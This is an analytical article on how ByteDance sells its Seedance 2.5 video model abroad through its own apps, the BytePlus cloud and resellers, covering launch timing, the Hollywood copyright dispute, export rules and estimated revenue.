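ByteDance sells Seedance 2.5 abroad through its own apps, through its cloud business BytePlus, and through resellers such as Cloudflare, Pika and the video studios. It earns money from all three, since no other company has the model's weights. The routes differ in which company holds the customer's account, which sets the price, and which is accountable if someone uses the model to make a fake video of a celebrity or copy a film character.

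### Apps, cloud and resellers compared

| | Dreamina and CapCut | BytePlus | Resellers and studios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the customer's account | ByteDance | ByteDance, though Amazon handles payment for sales through AWS Marketplace | The reseller or studio |
| Who sets the price | ByteDance | ByteDance, by price list or negotiation | The reseller or studio, after paying ByteDance |
| Who answers for misuse | ByteDance and the user | Probably the business that bought access, with ByteDance's filters as a backstop | Usually the developer or user, with ByteDance's filters as a backstop |

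CapCut has the widest reach, with a reported 736 million monthly mobile users according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, although only paying users got Seedance 2.0. Dreamina had Seedance 2.5 first. Its 3 August press release offered the model from $0.097 a second to new subscribers who bought a qualifying annual membership, and promised to match the prices of some comparable plans. The release didn't state the resolution, but the offer was below BytePlus's list price even for 480p, so a studio that paid list price would lose money by matching it.

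ByteDance can also decide what people may make in its own apps. When Seedance 2.0 came to CapCut abroad, users could not make videos from pictures or footage of real faces. CapCut also added visible watermarks and content credentials, data in the file that identify it as AI-generated, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026).

BytePlus serves companies that build the model into their own software. Its listing on AWS Marketplace covers Seedance 2.0 but not 2.5. Buyers pay through their Amazon bill, which saves large companies from setting up payments to a new supplier. They still negotiate the price with BytePlus and accept its licence, so ByteDance knows who its customers are. The listing had no customer reviews, so there is no sign yet that many companies buy this way.

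When ByteDance sells Seedance 2.5 through a reseller, it may not know who uses the model. The developer or video maker has an account with Pika or Wizstar, pays that company and complains to it when something goes wrong. Resellers also limit their own responsibility. Atlas Cloud states on its model page that it provides access to Seedance 2.5 and does not own it, and Cloudflare's terms make customers responsible for dealing with claims over what they make.

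In the spring it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also applied to videos made through other companies, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* pointed out. Some clearly can, because a reseller can't switch off a check that ByteDance runs on its own servers. When ByteDance opened the Seedance 2.0 API to businesses in April, new customers could not use real faces or custom avatars, according to Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026). Cloudflare's listing for Seedance 2.5 also warns of face and deepfake detection, but Cloudflare lets developers decide whether to include a watermark.

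### Why so many platforms had the model on 7 August

Either ByteDance opened one API that any company could use, or it arranged access with selected companies beforehand. OiiOii, Wizstar, Runway and, by its own account, AI Inspo all added the model on 7 August, which fits an open API well. ByteDance had already published its prices, so these companies could have prepared their websites and press releases without a private arrangement.

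Several companies claimed to be the first to offer Seedance 2.5, which suggests that many got access at about the same time. Bidnex made the claim for its marketing tool AlgoVideo and its animation tool AlgoMovie. In the same announcement, it said ByteDance opened the API to third parties on 7 August, but it didn't give an hour or claim early access.

Atlas Cloud advertised the model as "First on Atlas Cloud" in a banner above its guide *How to Access the Seedance 2.5 API Outside China*. In the guide itself, the company warns developers that resellers' pages may be marked "Coming Soon". Another Atlas Cloud guide, *Where Can Developers Access the Seedance 2.5 API?*, lists only ByteDance's two clouds as open and describes resellers as still in "prelaunch". Atlas Cloud probably wrote both guides before it had the model and added the banner later. Neither guide shows that Atlas Cloud offered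 the model before Bidnex, OiiOii or anyone else.

The evidence of advance access is better in China. At 2:27 p.m. on 7 August, less than half an hour after the API was due to open, 凤凰网 reported that Seedance 2.5 was already available on LibTV, TapNow and four other platforms. The list came with Volcano Engine's announcement, so ByteDance must have known beforehand which platforms would be ready. It had probably let them test the model, since Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, had talked in June about companies around the world testing it.

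The main evidence about overseas platforms is DoNews's 30 July report that Pika and others would get the model at the same time as Jimeng, a week before the API. DoNews was right about the launch date and the week's wait for the API, which makes its claim about Pika more believable, but no dated announcement from Pika confirms it. ByteDance also described Dreamina as "the first global platform to offer Seedance 2.5", which would be an odd claim if Pika had the model the same day.

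ByteDance probably prepared a few partners in advance, certainly in China and perhaps abroad, and then opened the API to everyone else. An open API is enough to explain how OiiOii, Wizstar and Bidnex launched on 7 August, and nothing they announced required special access.

Other companies added Seedance 2.5 on their own schedules. Layer, a website for making images, video and 3D models, added it on 10 August in a batch with six audio models and several 3D generators. Layer's *Release* (2026) describes it as a model for "image generation", so Layer does not seem to have treated it as a major launch. DomoAI (2026), a Singapore-based platform for anime video, launched it on 19 August together with MiniMax H3. DomoAI recommended Seedance for stories with recurring characters and H3 for music videos, and let new users try one of the features free.

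### A much slower start for Seedance 2.0

Six months earlier, ByteDance had taken about two months to do what it did with Seedance 2.5 in a week:

| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | second week of February | 31 July |
| API prices | early March | about 31 July |
| First ByteDance app abroad | late March | 31 July, according to ByteDance |
| API for businesses | 2 April (public test), 14 April (full opening) | 7 August |

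The March date comes from TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). ByteDance had reportedly shelved its plans to launch abroad because of disputes with Hollywood studios, and CapCut users outside China waited about six weeks.

Until 2 April, business customers also had to commit to spending about 10 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million. ByteDance then let them pay for what they used, but Wallstreetcn notes that the company limited how many videos new customers could generate at once.

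Cheng reports in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race* that in April, customers still had to sign an annual contract worth at least 10 million yuan to get the full version, which could handle many requests at once and work with the licensed likenesses of real people. Some smaller Chinese companies tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum. A reseller does something similar as a business, buying access in its own name and selling it in small amounts.

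By the time Seedance 2.5 was ready, ByteDance already had an international API, safeguards for real faces and a group of foreign resellers with working connections. OpenAI had announced in March that it would shut down Sora, and CnTechPost described the April opening as ByteDance's attempt to win some of the customers OpenAI was giving up. Platforms that had relied on Sora, as OiiOii did in its early tests, needed another supplier.

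### The dispute with Hollywood

Studios objected within days of Seedance 2.0's release. Users were posting clips of famous characters, and one clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt drew particular attention. On 13 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Disney had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Disney listed videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*, among others. It objected to the clips and to ByteDance's use of Disney material to benefit a commercial service.

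ByteDance promised within days to restrict the tool. By then, Paramount Skydance had also sent a letter, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026). On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent its own letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the association's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

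ByteDance and the MPA reached an agreement on 17 August, ten days after the Seedance 2.5 API opened. It covers the Seedance video models and the Seedream image models, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) reported that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding. Such documents often record the parties' intentions without giving either side much to enforce in court. Two days after the agreement, TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported new safeguards.

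钟 (2026), in *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录*, lists the main gaps: what material ByteDance may license, who checks that it keeps its promises, and how the two sides settle disagreements. An agreement with the Motion Picture Association might not settle the claims of individual studios such as Disney. The wider court fights over AI and copyright continue, according to Begeek's *ByteDance apaise Hollywood dans la bataille autour de l'IA générative* (2026).

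Resellers most need to know whether the agreement covers them. Begeek reports that it applies to all of ByteDance's AI tools and names TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, which are ByteDance's own apps. The new safeguards will also apply to requests from Vercel or Pika if ByteDance builds them into the service that runs the model, but not if it builds them only into its apps.

Hollywood has had a harder time with MiniMax, the maker of H3. Disney, Warner and other studios sued MiniMax instead of reaching an agreement with it. By December 2025 they were still trying to deliver the complaint to defendants in China and Singapore, and had to persuade the judge not to dismiss the case over the delay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). It would be much easier to deliver a complaint to an American reseller, which gives companies like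 Runway and Cloudflare a reason to want ByteDance's filters to work, even where their contracts pass the risk to customers.

### Did the dispute keep Seedance 2.5 out of the United States?

Seedance 2.5 reached the United States, but its release there in ByteDance's own apps may have been delayed. Seedance 2.0 had reached paying CapCut users in the country by the spring. The first rollout notices for Seedance 2.5 left out the United States, and ByteDance gave no reason.

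The copyright dispute may be the reason, since ByteDance was presumably still negotiating with the association when it published the notices. If so, ByteDance must have considered video a greater risk than images, because Dreamina offered a new image model in the United States at the same time, even though the association's February complaint had also covered ByteDance's image models. ByteDance could also have been short of computing power or launching in stages.

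Dreamina later offered Seedance 2.5 to some American customers, but Americans could already get it through other companies. Runway had the model on 7 August and Cloudflare had it by 13 August, both before the agreement with the studios.

In those first weeks, resellers brought ByteDance sales in the United States, where it had not yet promised the model in its own apps. There is no evidence that ByteDance planned this. But if it had wanted to keep Seedance 2.5 out of the country for legal reasons, it could have told resellers to block American customers, and nothing in their announcements suggests that it gave such an instruction.

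### Export controls and security rules

Neither of the two government measures that came up in the autumn would stop a foreign company from using Seedance 2.5 through an API. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

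If ByteDance runs Seedance on computers outside China for BytePlus customers and the final list covers such a model, the rule on deployment might still require ByteDance to get permission for the servers, even though customers could send requests freely. ByteDance could avoid this by generating the videos in China, but foreign customers might object to sending their material there.

In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about American companies' use of Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report on models with downloadable weights. Seedance's weights cannot be downloaded, so the report's concerns fit MiniMax H3 more closely. American officials could still raise a separate objection to ByteDance receiving customers' pictures and scripts.

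### What ByteDance earns from Seedance

ByteDance has not published its revenue from Seedance 2.5 or the share of Seedance revenue that comes from abroad. The available figures are mostly for Seedance 2.0 and Volcano Engine.

According to a rumour in June, Seedance 2.0 earned more than 1 billion yuan a month, or 33 to 40 million yuan a day, and received more than 80% of what makers of AI short dramas spent on such tools. Tan Dai told reporters on 23 June that all the revenue figures in circulation were too high, but didn't give a correct one, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026). He also said short dramas were a small part of the model's use and pointed to manufacturing, self-driving cars and robotics.

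Tan did say that Seedance had brought in more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to models in 2026. Cheng reports in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* that ByteDance raised the 2026 target for that revenue from 10 billion yuan to 15 billion in April. If Volcano Engine met the target and Seedance contributed half, the model would earn 7.5 billion yuan a year, or an average of 625 million a month (about $92 million). The rumoured 1 billion a month would be 80% of the target. Tan's two statements are therefore compatible, because Seedance could earn less than rumoured and still bring in more than half of the revenue.

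ByteDance's profit is even less certain. 凤凰网's *AI从业者：字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026) gives two outside estimates, 70% and 90%, of Seedance 2.0's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the videos. Tan told Cheng's sources at the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the real figure was not that high. Even at half the lower estimate, ByteDance would keep 35% of each sale, far more than a reseller that adds 5% would.

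Cheng also cites an estimate that "Dreamina" had revenue of 210 to 220 million yuan in April, most of it from Seedance 2.0. This is probably revenue from Jimeng, the Chinese version, because the article uses the name Dreamina for an app that had the model over the Lunar New Year holiday, before Seedance 2.0 was released abroad. The estimate is therefore not a reliable measure of revenue from foreign customers.

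Kuaishou's Kling, a rival to Seedance, earned more than 1 billion yuan in 2025, and over 70% of it came from abroad, according to 钛媒体's *可灵成不了Seedance*. That is at least 700 million yuan, or about $100 million, from foreign customers in a year when Kling was ahead of Seedance. With a stronger model, ByteDance could hope to earn more than that abroad in 2026, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

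By September, growth in China seemed to be slowing. In 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, an unnamed person close to ByteDance said Seedance revenue had begun to fall because of MiniMax H3, which had taken about 20% of the market's customers, mostly small ones. Salespeople who had refused discounts in the first half of the year were now offering them. A company that spent nearly 1 million yuan a month on Seedance 2.5, enough for about 180 hours of 720p video at list price, could get roughly 12% off. These claims come from anonymous sources, one of whom sells Seedance access, but the discounts are consistent with a more competitive market.

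### What ByteDance gains and loses through resellers

Resellers help ByteDance reach more customers. A developer who wants to try one clip is unlikely to open a BytePlus account, but may already have one with Vercel or Cloudflare. ByteDance gets these sales without advertising, collecting small payments or answering beginners' questions. The studios also do work that ByteDance would otherwise have to do, such as OiiOii's scripts and storyboards or Wizstar's translated presenters, and each finished film requires more clips from the model.

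Resellers also suit ByteDance's goal for the second half of 2026. According to Cheng, Seedance 2.0 had the second-largest share of the world market, behind Google's Veo, which had almost half, and Volcano Engine wanted to be first. A clip sold through Pika presumably counts towards that share as much as one sold on Dreamina.

When a platform offers many models, customers can move to the best one very quickly. Before Seedance 2.0 came out, video makers in China divided their work among several models and used Kling the most. They could switch to Seedance 2.0 without closing an account or signing a new contract, and Cheng reports that it accounted for nearly 70% of requests at one leading video platform after its release.

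But customers can leave just as easily, which is the main drawback of selling through resellers. Zhou Zhipeng, co-founder of a Chinese production company, signed a 10-million-yuan contract with Volcano Engine, but he hesitated because it would tie his company to Seedance for a year, even if a better model appeared. A studio customer with a balance of credits has made no such commitment and can choose H3 for the next shot.

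钛媒体 describes production companies that send their hardest shots to Seedance and the rest to cheaper models, which could take 20%, 30% or even half of a project away from ByteDance. One subcontractor in Zhengzhou told 钛媒体 that his team used Seedance 2.5 for a character's first close-up and other shots meant to impress the client, and went back to Seedance 2.0 or something even cheaper for the rest.

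If a platform chooses the model for each shot, its customers may not care which one it uses. ByteDance then becomes one supplier among several, and the platform can push for a lower price. ByteDance's competitors run some of these platforms. MiniMax opened a workspace called MiniMax Design after it released H3, and its customers can also use Seedance there. ByteDance gets paid for those clips, but the customer's account is with MiniMax, which can suggest its own model next time.

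ByteDance may also learn less from customers who use Seedance through a reseller. Cheng reports that more than 1,000 people evaluate data for Seedance, and that the data team collects user feedback to improve the model. On Dreamina, ByteDance can see which clips people keep, extend or correct. When a request comes through a reseller, ByteDance probably doesn't find out what the customer thought of the clip unless the customer sends it back for editing.

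How much this costs ByteDance depends on Seedance's lead over other models. In September, the people 钛媒体 interviewed still considered Seedance the best, especially for realistic people and complicated movement. One drama company had spent 150,000 yuan to run H3 on its own machines, but sometimes waited almost two hours for a clip of the quality it needed. It decided to keep buying Seedance. As long as customers make that choice, platforms that offer many models will keep sending ByteDance work.

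ByteDance is nevertheless taking on more of the production process itself. In August it was testing Seedance Studio, which takes a project from planning through generation and corrections to a finished film, according to 钛媒体. The service competes directly with OiiOii and Topview, which buy or resell ByteDance's model. ByteDance could undercut them on price, but it would risk driving its resellers to H3 and Kling.
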